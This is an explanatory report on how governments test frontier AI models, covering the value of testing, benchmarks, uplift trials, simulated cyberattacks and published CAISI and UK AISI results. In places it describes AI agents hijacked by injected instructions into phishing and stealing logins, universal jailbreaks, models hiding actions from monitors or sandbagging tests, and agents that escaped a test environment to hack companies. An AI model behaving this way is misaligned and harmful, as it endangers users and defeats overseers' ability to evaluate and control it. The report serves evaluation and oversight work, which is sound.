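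In 1,000 hypothetical cases where p is 10 percent, the risk is real in 100, and the test catches 90 of them. The risk is not real in the other 900, and the test wrongly gives a warning in 90 of those. After a warning, the chance that the risk is real is 90 out of 180, or 50 percent, and the government should choose strict rules. After an all-clear, the chance is 10 out of 820, or about 1 percent, and the government should choose light rules.

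If the government follows the test and the risk is real, the expected cost is 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 100 = 28. If the risk is not real, it is 0.1 × 10 = 1. The overall expected cost is therefore 28p + (1 − p), or 1 + 27p. At p = 10 percent this is 3.7, compared with 10 without the test, so the test lowers the expected cost by 6.3.

At p = 1 percent, 10 of the 1,000 cases are dangerous. The test catches 9 of them and gives 99 false alarms, so a warning raises the probability of danger to 8.3 percent. That is still below 11 percent, so the government keeps light rules whatever the result, and the test is worth nothing. At p = 90 percent, an all-clear lowers the probability only to 50 percent, so the government keeps strict rules, and the test is again worth nothing.

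| Probability of severe risk | Cost of the better choice with no test | Cost if the government follows the imperfect test | Value of a perfect test | Value of the imperfect test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 1 | 1.27 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 10 percent | 10 | 3.7 | 8 | 6.3 |
| 50 percent | 15 | 14.5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 90 percent | 19 | 25.3 | 1 | 0 |

The imperfect test can change the decision only where 1 + 27p is lower than both 100p and 10 + 10p, which is when p is between about 1.4 and 53 percent. The yearly budget barely affects that range. Ten years of it would cost 0.84, and a single decision of this kind would justify that expense only if p were between about 2.5 and 48 percent.

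A government that follows every test result can end up worse off than if it had not tested. At a 90 percent risk, following the test would lead to a loss of 25.3, compared with 19 under strict rules. The theorem that information never hurts assumes that the decision-maker knows when to ignore it, and a frightened or complacent government may not.

### How far to trust the calculation

The test's accuracy matters a great deal. If it were wrong only 1 percent of the time, it could change the decision for anyone who puts the risk between about 0.1 and 92 percent, so good testers are worth much more than merely having testers. But accuracy alone is a poor guide to a test's value. In Bickel's example, perfect knowledge of a well would be worth about $4 million to an oil company. If the company doesn't mind risk, his formula values a seismic survey that has a correlation of 0.5 with the well's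 true value at only about $0.8 million, a fifth of that amount rather than half. In the AI example, the test that is right 90 percent of the time has 79 percent of a perfect test's value when p is 10 percent, but only 10 percent of it when p is 50 percent.

Tests of AI are likely to be far from perfect. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with other scholars that AI's risks are hard to establish before deployment. For example, Microsoft's early Bing chatbot behaved erratically in long conversations, apparently because its developers had not expected people to talk to it for more than a few turns. The problem was obvious afterwards, but the developers' testing missed it.

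The argument still doesn't hold at every level of risk when the stakes are higher. Suppose that light rules would lead to a loss of 1,000 if the risk is real, ten times as much as before. Strict rules then become the better choice above a probability of about 1 percent, and the imperfect test can change the decision only between about 0.1 and 8.4 percent. The larger loss gives some sceptics a reason to want the test, but people who put the risk at 20 percent no longer need it, because they would want strict rules whatever the result. Multiplying a small probability by an enormous loss may therefore justify strict rules without justifying more research.

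The value of a government test also depends on what others already know. Developers test their own models, and so do independent groups, so a government test is worth only what it adds to their findings. Bickel notes that the value of several pieces of information together is not, in general, the sum of their separate values.

A more basic objection is that nobody knows p. Narayanan and Kapoor reject such probabilities for AI as guesses. Analysts speak of deep uncertainty when experts do not know, or the parties cannot agree on, how likely the outcomes are or how the system works. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, warns that seeking better predictions can be counterproductive in such cases, and recommends methods that aim at better decisions instead. One is to test a policy against many possible futures and see where it fails.

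In the example, people who put the risk at 3 percent and people who put it at 40 percent can both want the test without settling their dispute. But people who put it at 0.1 percent or 95 percent have no reason to pay for the test, since no result would change their minds about the rules. Information alone therefore does not justify the capacity at every level of risk, and people at the two ends need other reasons to support it.

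### Reasons for people who have already made up their minds

Governments buy AI whatever they believe about catastrophe. New York City released a chatbot, evidently without enough testing, that told businesses to break the law, as Narayanan and Kapoor recount. According to IFP, nobody in the federal government has the resources to find out whether AI systems already in use on its secure networks have weaknesses an attacker could exploit. Safer purchasing is probably the best reason for a sceptic to support government testing, because the benefit comes from catching ordinary faults. But it does not justify the whole budget. Checking whether a chatbot gives correct tax advice is a different job from finding out whether a model could help somebody make a biological weapon, and a small office serving many agencies could do much of the first job.

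Some questions need agreed standards more than test results. IFP's examples are how to build a secure government data centre and how to organise incident response. Winter and Bullock add how to protect AI models from foreign spies, where government has decades of experience that companies lack. They suggest making compliance a condition of federal contracts, as the Defense Department already does for cybersecurity. A sceptic about AI risk can support such standards, because a stolen model is a commercial loss even if it is not dangerous. But industry groups and other parts of NIST also write standards, so the need for them is a weaker reason to employ specialists in frontier models.

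Comparing American and foreign models informs other decisions, such as what to restrict in export controls and whether a power company should run a Chinese model. Someone certain that AI will never cause a catastrophe may still be unsure whether a particular foreign model contains a backdoor, and the information could be valuable for that decision. Accuracy is a problem here too. IFP calls tests for backdoors an open research problem, so a clean result would prove little for now. IFP also says industry is already very good at measuring general capabilities, which leaves the government with the harder and less reliable part of the comparison.

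A sceptic may also want to rebut false alarms, and so head off the crude measures that Fist and colleagues fear. In the worked example, a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1 percent expects a loss of about 10 from strict rules and about 0.1 from light rules. If politicians would follow the test, the sceptic gains from it as long as the chance that they would otherwise choose strict rules is more than about 10 percent. Below that, the test's own false alarms would outweigh its benefits. By a similar calculation, somebody who puts the risk at 99 percent gains from the test unless politicians are already about 90 percent likely to choose strict rules.

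People with fixed opinions can therefore want evidence to persuade others, which extends the argument much further towards both ends of the range of risk than the value of information does. But this depends on politicians and the public trusting the agency. An all-clear would not reassure people who suspect the officials of favouring the industry.

People who are nearly sure of severe risk have one more reason to support government testing capacity, because strict rules need skilled officials to carry them out. In the example, strict rules reduce the cost of a real danger from 100 to 20. If unskilled officials lost 1 percent of that saving, the loss would be 0.8, nearly ten times the yearly budget. Handing the work to private regulators would not remove this need. Winter and Bullock point out that the main proposals for doing so still rely on a competent government office to oversee those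 regulators.

The technical skill needed for enforcement depends on the rules. Officials can enforce a duty to publish a safety plan, such as California's, by checking documents, but they cannot apply a rule that takes effect when a model reaches a certain ability unless somebody can measure that ability. A government that wanted to halt or slow AI development would also have to check that companies and foreign rivals had complied. Fist and colleagues want CAISI and industry to lead a consortium to develop tools for this, with hardware test sites and a fully verifiable data centre. That work needs specialists in chips and data centres as well as people who test models, so an agency built to verify compliance would hire quite different staff from one built to evaluate new releases.

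## How does a government test a frontier model?

### Getting access to the model

A government test starts with a voluntary agreement between the agency and the developer. In May 2026 CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models the public had never used, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. In Britain, the AI Security Institute lists a new research memorandum with Google DeepMind among its recent work.

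Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards, so that refusals do not hide the models' abilities. Outside groups may not get such versions. When the non-profit SecureBio tested an unreleased model on a protein design task with possible harmful uses, the model's frequent refusals limited SecureBio's analysis.

The United States also has a separate, voluntary 30-day review, which President Trump requested in June 2026 and which covers only hacking ability. The government asks for a model only if the model passes a secret threshold on a classified benchmark (a standardised test). The 30 days come before the model's first release to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. An earlier plan allowed 90 days, according to Mondaq. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models*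 reports that Trump withdrew a draft in May partly because its review window was longer. Thirty days is a short time to set up tests, run them, find out what went wrong and run them again.

### Choosing which dangers to test for

No agency can test everything a general-purpose model does, so government testers concentrate on a few areas where it could cause severe harm, mainly cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and loss of human control over AI.

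In cybersecurity, the model may carry out the attack itself. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the House Republican Policy Committee's summary of the June order, describes models that find unknown vulnerabilities, write working attacks and run complex operations with little human help. Testers can let a model try these tasks on an isolated system and see whether it succeeds.

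To make a biological or chemical weapon, a person still has to obtain materials and do laboratory work, and testers can't ask volunteers to make one. They therefore use substitutes, such as written questions, planning exercises or harmless laboratory tasks that need similar skills.

Loss of control means an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop it. This can happen without a malicious user. Testers look for abilities that such a system would need, such as copying itself to another computer or hiding its actions from a monitor, and for any tendency to use them when nobody has asked. They measure abilities by trying to get the model's best performance, and tendencies by giving it an ordinary job and watching what it does.

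The dangers a government tests for are partly a political choice. UK AISI has also studied how chatbots persuade people, in large experiments published in *Science*, whereas CAISI's mandate centres on national security.

### Building a question set: DualChem

DualChem, a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions, came out of a research agreement that CAISI signed in February 2025 with Scale AI, a company that builds tests and training data for AI. Scale asked which area of national security to begin with, and the government chose chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Government specialists then helped set the scope and question categories. Chemists wrote the questions, which range from designing molecules to purifying them, and PhD-level reviewers checked each one (Sehwag, *Introducing DualChem*, 2026). Scale published the results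 in October 2026, 20 months after the agreement.

"Dual-use" knowledge can serve good or harmful purposes. Many safety tests use openly harmful requests, but DualChem uses questions that a graduate student might ask, such as how to synthesise a protein. The same process could produce a useful material or a dangerous one.

Scale tested about 30 frontier models on the questions. They answered roughly 50 percent correctly on average, and the best reached about 67 percent. Scale also recorded whether each model recognised a question as dual-use and whether it answered. The models often recognised the risk and usually answered anyway. Sehwag, who led the research, had expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. The models' ratings of how serious the questions were agreed only weakly with experts' ratings.

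A model that refused every dual-use question would be useless to chemists, so answering one is not necessarily a failure. A score of 67 percent also does not mean that a model could take an amateur two thirds of the way to a chemical weapon. If a project needed ten independent steps and the model got each one right 67 percent of the time, it would get all ten right less than 2 percent of the time. A user who noticed the mistakes and asked again would do better, but a question set does not measure how much better.

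Scale keeps the questions secret because a model trained on a published test may have memorized the answers. Developers can also tune their models to well-known tests. But secrecy prevents outside researchers from checking whether the questions are good and the official answers are right.

Even secret questions become less informative as models improve. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates how hard each question is and how sharply it separates strong candidates from weak ones. It found that many biology tasks no longer give useful information about new models. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that may matter more for real risks, and an average over the whole test can hide those gains.

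### NIST's evaluation platform

In July 2026 another part of NIST, its Technology Test and Evaluation Division, launched a platform for secret tests called AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). As NIST (2026) describes it, an organisation that holds unpublished data gives it to NIST, along with a task to perform on it. A developer submits a model, and NIST runs the model on the data in a closed environment and publishes the score. The developer never receives the data, and the data's owner learns how leading models perform without running the test itself.

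AITE began with three tests and results from a single model. In one test, the model receives a picture of electrical measurements from a quantum dot, a tiny semiconductor device, and estimates the probabilities that the picture shows no dot, one dot or two. NIST compares these estimates with experts' labels. NIST's *AITE Test Results* reports an average squared error of 0.27 for an example model, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.30. The interval helps readers judge whether a small gap between two models could be due to chance. The other two tests concern genetic variants and events in videos.

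None of the first three AITE tests measures a danger, although Defense One (2026) described AITE as focused on safety analysis. They show whether a model is good enough for a useful job, which is closer to what a government needs to know when it buys AI. NIST hopes to add hundreds of tests, some on sensitive data but none on classified data, so tests on the most secret questions about weapons will have to be run elsewhere. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs* warns that a score on the current tasks may not carry over to new ones.

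### Getting the model's best performance

Elicitation means getting a model's best performance, so that a test does not understate its abilities. Testers may rewrite the instructions, let the model search the web or run code, or give it longer to reason. They also build scaffolding, software around the model that keeps notes, divides a long task into steps and lets the model check its own work. IFP points out that finding the most effective setup takes experiments. Testers often have to repeat the experiments for the next model, because a setup that suits one may hold back another.

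Criminals may have months after a release to find a good setup, while the testers may have had three weeks. If improvements to the setup are still raising the score when time runs out, the testers should treat their last result as a minimum. Unequal effort also distorts comparisons. An agency that spends a month on an American model and a day on a Chinese one will probably overstate the American lead.

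A published score is hard to interpret without the details of the setup. *How UK AISI and EvalEval Are Making Benchmark Results Reproducible* (Ghosh, 2026) announced UK AISI's work with EvalEval, a research coalition. IFP's proposed budget for a fully equipped CAISI allocates $24.6 million a year to developing tests and standards and $13.7 million a year to running tests and following the field. The $13.7 million would also have to cover elicitation.

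### Comparing the model with people

A model's score of 50 percent could be alarming or trivial, depending on how people do on the same questions. Testers therefore collect a human baseline, usually from experts, novices with internet access, or both. In the DualChem research, people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32 percent without AI and about 48 percent with it. The improvement a person gets from using the model is called uplift.

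Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, measured uplift by comparing novices who could use AI models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Those with AI were about four times as accurate, and on some tasks they beat experts. But they did not get the best results the models could produce, which suggests that testing novices can understate the danger from a more skilled user.

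One study found a fourfold improvement in biology and the other a 50% improvement in chemistry, but this doesn't show that AI helps more with biology, because the participants, tasks and scoring were different. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against such comparisons and recommends reporting uplift separately for each kind of user. A lone amateur mostly gains information but still struggles with the practical work, while an organised group can pool its skills and equipment. A state's weapons programme may gain little in relative terms, but a small improvement could matter more because it already has specialists and laboratories. Testers should also measure planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from mistakes separately.

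Uplift studies are slow and expensive, and small ones provide only weak evidence. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which 20 novices planned on paper how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, ten using the developer's Beam model and ten using Kimi K3, an existing model. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero. The report concludes that neither model gives novices material help.

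The trial cannot support that conclusion. It had no group without AI, so it could not measure what either model added, and the many zeros may only mean that the task was too hard or the marking too strict. It was also far too small. In the trial, one in ten Beam users and two in ten Kimi users scored above zero. If those were the true rates, the usual formula shows that researchers would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

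### Simulated networks and attacks on safeguards

To test whether a model can carry out a long cyberattack, testers build a cyber range, a simulated network with staff accounts, file servers and ordinary security flaws. Asking the model questions about hacking reveals little about this ability. Testers give the model a starting point and a goal, such as reading a file on a protected machine, and let it work for hours. A real attack has many steps, so they record how far the model got as well as whether it reached the goal. If a model completes 15 of 20 steps, its successor may complete them all. Testers also repeat the exercise, because the same model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

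A simulated network is often easier to attack than a real one because it may have no security staff watching for intruders. Testers can add alarms and defenders to make it more realistic. They also have to seal it off from the internet. The OpenAI agents that hacked outside companies in July 2026 had first escaped from a locked test environment.

Tests of ability work best with the safeguards off. In a stress test of the safeguards, staff take the model as the public will receive it and try to make it do things its developer trained it to refuse. Almost any safeguard fails eventually, so the useful measure is how many hours an expert needed to break it and whether the same method then worked reliably for other requests. The testers report the weaknesses privately to the developer, the developer tries to fix them, and the testers try again.

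Testers have to consider the results on a model's abilities and its safeguards together, because weak safeguards do little harm if the model has no dangerous abilities, while a very capable model may be safe to release only if its safeguards are strong. For an open-weight model, ability matters most, because anyone who downloads the model can try to remove its safeguards.

### Reading the transcripts and reporting the result

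IFP says that after a test, evaluators must comb through hundreds of pages of the model's written reasoning to see whether it solved a problem by brute force or failed because the question was faulty. The model may also have found an answer that a tester left in a file by mistake. In each case, the score doesn't reflect the model's ability. In biology or chemistry, evaluators need expert knowledge, since a plan that looks convincing to a programmer may contain an error that would make it fail in the laboratory.

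The developer needs the details to fix problems, and officials need a judgement they can act on. In the United States, evaluators from several agencies give regular feedback through the taskforce that CAISI convenes. Publishing the results is harder, because a full account of a dangerous ability could help someone use it. But secrecy hides mistakes and political pressure. ABC News reported in November 2026 that CAISI had stopped publishing its research.

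The same problem is worse for the classified hacking benchmark, because nobody outside can catch an error. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reports that the director of the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they would not depend on developers for money. The administration has shown little interest in openness so far. It declined to hand over key documents about the framework after a freedom-of-information lawsuit by the non-profit Protect Democracy Project, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release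 Information on AI Testing Framework*.

### What a government can add, and what it lacks

A government can use its classified knowledge to write better tests. Officials who guard nuclear weapons or track terrorist groups may know which steps have caused real attempts to fail. A test that concentrates on those steps reveals more about the danger than a longer test of general knowledge. For this reason, IFP expects CAISI to develop its chemical, biological and nuclear tests with the Energy Department and the Department of Homeland Security. CAISI's agreements also support testing in classified environments. A government can also compare unreleased models from rival companies, which are unlikely to show them to one another.

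Companies may feel obliged to take part in voluntary testing, but officials still have no right to choose which version they test, extend the testing period or examine how a company uses its models internally.

Outside auditors may fill part of this gap. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that leading American AI companies agreed to hire them by 31 December 2026. But these auditors would depend on the companies for their fees, and would not necessarily have access to classified information about threats.

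### What a test cannot show

If a model fails a task, the testers learn only that it failed with their setup, in the attempts they made. Suppose a model completes an attack once in every 50 attempts on average. It would fail all 20 attempts in a test about two times out of three, and the testers would probably report that it could not carry out the attack. An attacker who made 100 attempts would have an 87 percent chance of at least one success. More attempts reduce this problem but do not remove it, and better elicitation may reveal an ability that no number of attempts with a poor setup would have shown.

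A model may also behave differently because it is being tested. Models sometimes write in their reasoning that a situation looks like an evaluation, and the International AI Safety Report 2026 found that they had become better at telling tests from real use. A model that recognises a test might behave unusually well, making a check for dangerous tendencies too reassuring. It might also deliberately do badly to hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, search the written reasoning for signs of suspicion, and compare results with the model's behaviour after release. None of these methods is reliable, because a model need not write down everything that affects its behaviour.

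A test result applies to one version of a model at one time. Testers who work before release often examine a checkpoint, a saved copy from a particular stage of training, and the developer may keep changing the model afterwards. Once it is released, users find better ways to work with it, and other companies build new tools around it. An accurate report can be out of date within months, which is one reason CAISI's agreements also cover testing after release.

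## What has government testing found, and who has used it?

CAISI and UK AISI have published detailed results on how well models hack, how much they help people with laboratory work and how easily their safeguards fail. There is less evidence that these results changed anyone's decisions. The evidence is best for faults that a company or agency could repair quickly, and for warnings that Britain's cybersecurity agency passed on to businesses.

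### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek

In September 2025 CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. The Trump administration had directed it, in the AI Action Plan, to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models. CAISI used 19 benchmarks, including private ones it had built with universities and other federal agencies. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20 percent more tasks.

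CAISI also tested whether malicious instructions could hijack an AI agent during a user's task. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on American frontier models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

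The hijacking result matters to any company that wants an AI agent to read its email, whatever the company thinks about catastrophic risk. The jailbreaking result matters less than it appears to, because a criminal can strip the refusals from open-weight models such as DeepSeek's. Commerce Secretary Lutnick said the evaluation showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". His claim goes well beyond the evaluation, which tested models from only one Chinese developer.

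CAISI (2026) tested a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026 and published the results on May 1. To combine nine benchmarks in five subjects into one score, it used a version of item response theory. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of solving the task is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

On CAISI's published scale, a lead of 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time. CAISI judged V4 Pro about as capable as GPT-5, which put it roughly eight months behind the American frontier.

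DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with American models that were only two months old. The choice of tests explains most of the disagreement. V4 Pro came within six percentage points of GPT-5.5 on graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics. It scored 44 percent to GPT-5.5's 78 percent on a private software test that CAISI built, and an estimated 32 percent to 71 percent on difficult hacking challenges.

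CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, ran the model with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check its setup. But the eight-month figure depends on CAISI's decision to weight the five subjects equally, and a buyer who needed only mathematics would see almost no gap.

CAISI reached opposite conclusions about cost in the two evaluations. In 2025 it found that one American model performed about as well as DeepSeek's best and cost 35 percent less. In 2026 V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53 percent lower to 41 percent higher. CAISI published the 2026 result while its parent department was promoting American AI, which is some evidence that politics did not decide what it reported.

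Republican senator Ted Budd cited both evaluations in a June letter to two White House officials, after reports that officials had ordered CAISI to stop publishing its findings (Budd 2026). He argued that CAISI's work helps researchers and businesses avoid unsafe Chinese platforms, but he did not name any that had done so. There is no public evidence that either evaluation changed an export control, a federal purchase or a company's choice of model. The potential audience for such evaluations is large, since NIST reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models rose nearly 1,000 percent between January and September 2025.

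### Two years of British results

UK AISI has tested a wider range of abilities. In December 2025 it published its first public summary, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, based on tests of more than 30 frontier systems since 2023.

| What UK AISI measured | Early result | Latest result in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking tasks suited to an apprentice | Under 9 percent solved (late 2023) | 50 percent solved |
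| Software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5 percent solved (late 2023) | Over 40 percent solved (mid-2025) |
| Open-ended biology questions, compared with PhD-level experts | 40 percent below the experts (2022) | 60 percent above them (2025) |
| Simplified self-replication tasks | Under 5 percent solved (early 2023) | Over 60 percent solved (summer 2025) |

Experts scored only 38 percent on the biology questions. A model that scored 60 percent higher than the experts therefore got about 61 percent, and still answered many questions wrong.

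Results from people using the models are more informative. UK AISI asked non-experts to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. Those with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions as those with only the internet. The confidence interval was 2.8 to 7.9, so the benefit was large even at the low end. If 20 percent of the internet group had succeeded, an odds ratio of 4.7 would mean about 54 percent of the AI group did.

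UK AISI also reported that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who consulted it more did better. The second finding is weaker evidence, because people who asked more questions may also have been more careful.

The self-replication tasks cover steps an AI system would have to complete to copy itself to other computers, such as buying computing power. The models did well on early steps and struggled with later ones, and UK AISI thought the models were unlikely to succeed in the real world. It had also found no model that deliberately did badly on a test without being told to.

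Some of the scores are probably too low. When staff spent two weeks improving the tools and instructions for one model, its hacking score rose by almost ten percentage points. The improved setup could also match an ordinary setup's score while using about 13 percent as much text.

According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), officials will use the findings to inform policy, companies will use them to strengthen safeguards, and national security agencies will receive them. The factsheet does not name a policy that changed. UK AISI did not set out to compare developers, so the report does not identify which companies' models did well or badly and would be of little help to a hospital choosing between two products.

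People who doubt that AI poses severe risks may find other parts of this research more useful. UK AISI reported that over a third of British citizens had used AI for emotional support or social interaction. It says it has also studied whether chatbots misinform voters and run a pilot study with the government's Future of Work Unit on how much AI raises productivity in common tasks. However, a university or survey company could do much of this without secure facilities or early access to models.

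### How far open-weight models lag

Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model that can carry out a dangerous attack. UK AISI therefore wanted to know how soon open-weight models match the hacking abilities of the best closed models, whose parameters stay private.

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks, ranging from novice to expert level. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and V4 Pro matched a closed model released five months before it. Staff also ran the models on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier.

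From these results UK AISI estimated a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The estimate fits GLM-5.2 better than V4 Pro. On the simulated network, V4 Pro did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and not at the frontier. UK AISI treated the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few networks but many short tasks. It also put little effort into improving the open-weight models' performance on the tests, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

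The prices may matter as much to an attacker. One full attempt at the network cost about $85 with a leading closed model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with the closed model, although each would probably get less far. Safeguards did little to stop staff, who asked again when V4 Pro occasionally refused a task.

UK AISI described the gap as time for defenders to prepare. It did not name anyone who had changed plans because of the estimate, and it said the findings reinforced advice that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cybersecurity agency, had already given. It warned that the estimate could not be used to predict how soon open-weight models would match the closed models released that April. Later in July, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested another open-weight model, Kimi K3, and found that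 it was worse at hacking than the leading American closed models.

A business that wants a cheap model to run on its own computers can use the same figures to judge what it would give up. But UK AISI cautioned that its results applied only to hacking, so the business would also need a comparison on its own kind of work.

### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

When UK AISI published its Trends Report, models could often complete the easiest early stage of a simulated network attack but rarely the next ones. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack, from start to finish. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model averaged 16.

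| Simulated network | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (April 2026) | Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones (spring 2026) | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 in the first report, 3 of 10 in a later one |
| The Last Ones (May 2026) | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (May 2026) | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy (December 2026) | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
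| Zero Energy (December 2026) | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy (December 2026) | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives the first result for GPT-5.5, and UK AISI's later figures appear in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* (2026). Mythos Preview's rise from three successes to six is weak evidence of improvement by itself, because two equally able versions would differ by at least that much by chance more than a third of the time. Completing the Cooling Tower network is stronger evidence, because no model had done it before.

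The Last Ones was a small, weakly defended network with vulnerabilities that testers had planted. No staff tried to stop the intruder, and setting off alarms carried no penalty for the model. UK AISI said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system, and that networks without defences would soon be too easy to show differences between the best models. UK AISI then built harder networks in consultation with the NCSC.

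Zero Energy, the hardest, has stronger security controls and no planted route for the attacker. On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every completed run. An unrelated infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing power.

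The conditions still favoured the attacker. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, nobody was watching the network for intruders, and a setup error gave the model a head start. A member of the public who asked the released model to attack a company would face safeguards, and the company might have a security team. But a determined expert may be able to get around the safeguards. By the end of 2025, UK AISI had found a way to do so in every system it had tested.

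The NCSC responded to the Zero Energy result on the day UK AISI published it. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), it told organisations that AI had changed the risks they face. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC advised them to reassess those risks, expose less of their systems to the internet and install security updates within hours. This is the clearest public case of a British test result leading another agency to act. It is too early to know whether organisations have followed the advice.

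In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, said frontier AI could transform hacking within months. According to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), software makers then issued security updates at record rates, and attacks had not risen comparably by late September. But government tests were only one cause of the updates. Using Mythos, Mozilla's developers fixed more security bugs in the Firefox browser in April than in the previous 15 months combined.

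In November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). It partly blamed cheap, capable open models. The attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and the NCSC said their tools gave them no new capability. Its evidence came from incidents that organisations reported, not from a simulated network.

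Even someone who expects AI to cause nothing worse than an increase in ordinary crime has reason to value the network tests. After the April result, UK AISI advised doing the basics, such as installing updates and controlling who has access. Zero Energy suggests that organisations with stronger controls, which might otherwise have assumed the warnings didn't apply to them, should also worry.

### Faults that testers found and companies repaired

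Developers can fix some of the faults that testing finds without any change of policy. In September 2025 OpenAI described its work with both government bodies and reported that CAISI had found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. An attacker who combined them with a hijacking attack could take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI's attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day.

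OpenAI's engineers had at first believed that nobody could exploit the vulnerabilities, so the government testers caught something the company had missed. The vulnerabilities also endangered ordinary customers, and a user who thinks talk of catastrophe is absurd would still want them fixed.

UK AISI concentrates on universal jailbreaks, methods that defeat a model's refusals across a wide range of malicious requests. In one test of safeguards against biological misuse, an expert needed ten minutes to find and use a method that was already public. On a model released six months later, an expert needed more than seven hours and had to invent a new one.

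UK AISI credits the improvement to extra layers of protection, such as real-time monitoring of conversations, and to companies finding and fixing universal jailbreaks faster. Its staff helped find some of those jailbreaks, but it does not estimate how much of the improvement would have happened anyway. Basic jailbreaks still worked on some recent models, and protection was generally weaker outside biology. In February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated method that produced universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

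More capable models do not automatically have better safeguards. In data from a public competition, a model's general ability accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in how well it resisted attacks. UK AISI concluded that resistance depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into it. Outside testing may therefore be useful even when a company is good at building models, since customers cannot judge a model's safeguards by the quality of its answers.

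Testers have also used frontier models to repair the government's own systems. Over two weeks in 2026, UK AISI's engineers asked several models to look for errors in the settings of a test copy of their research platform. AISI says they found and fixed several, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. The UK Government Cyber Coordination Centre published a similar exercise it carried out with the institute.

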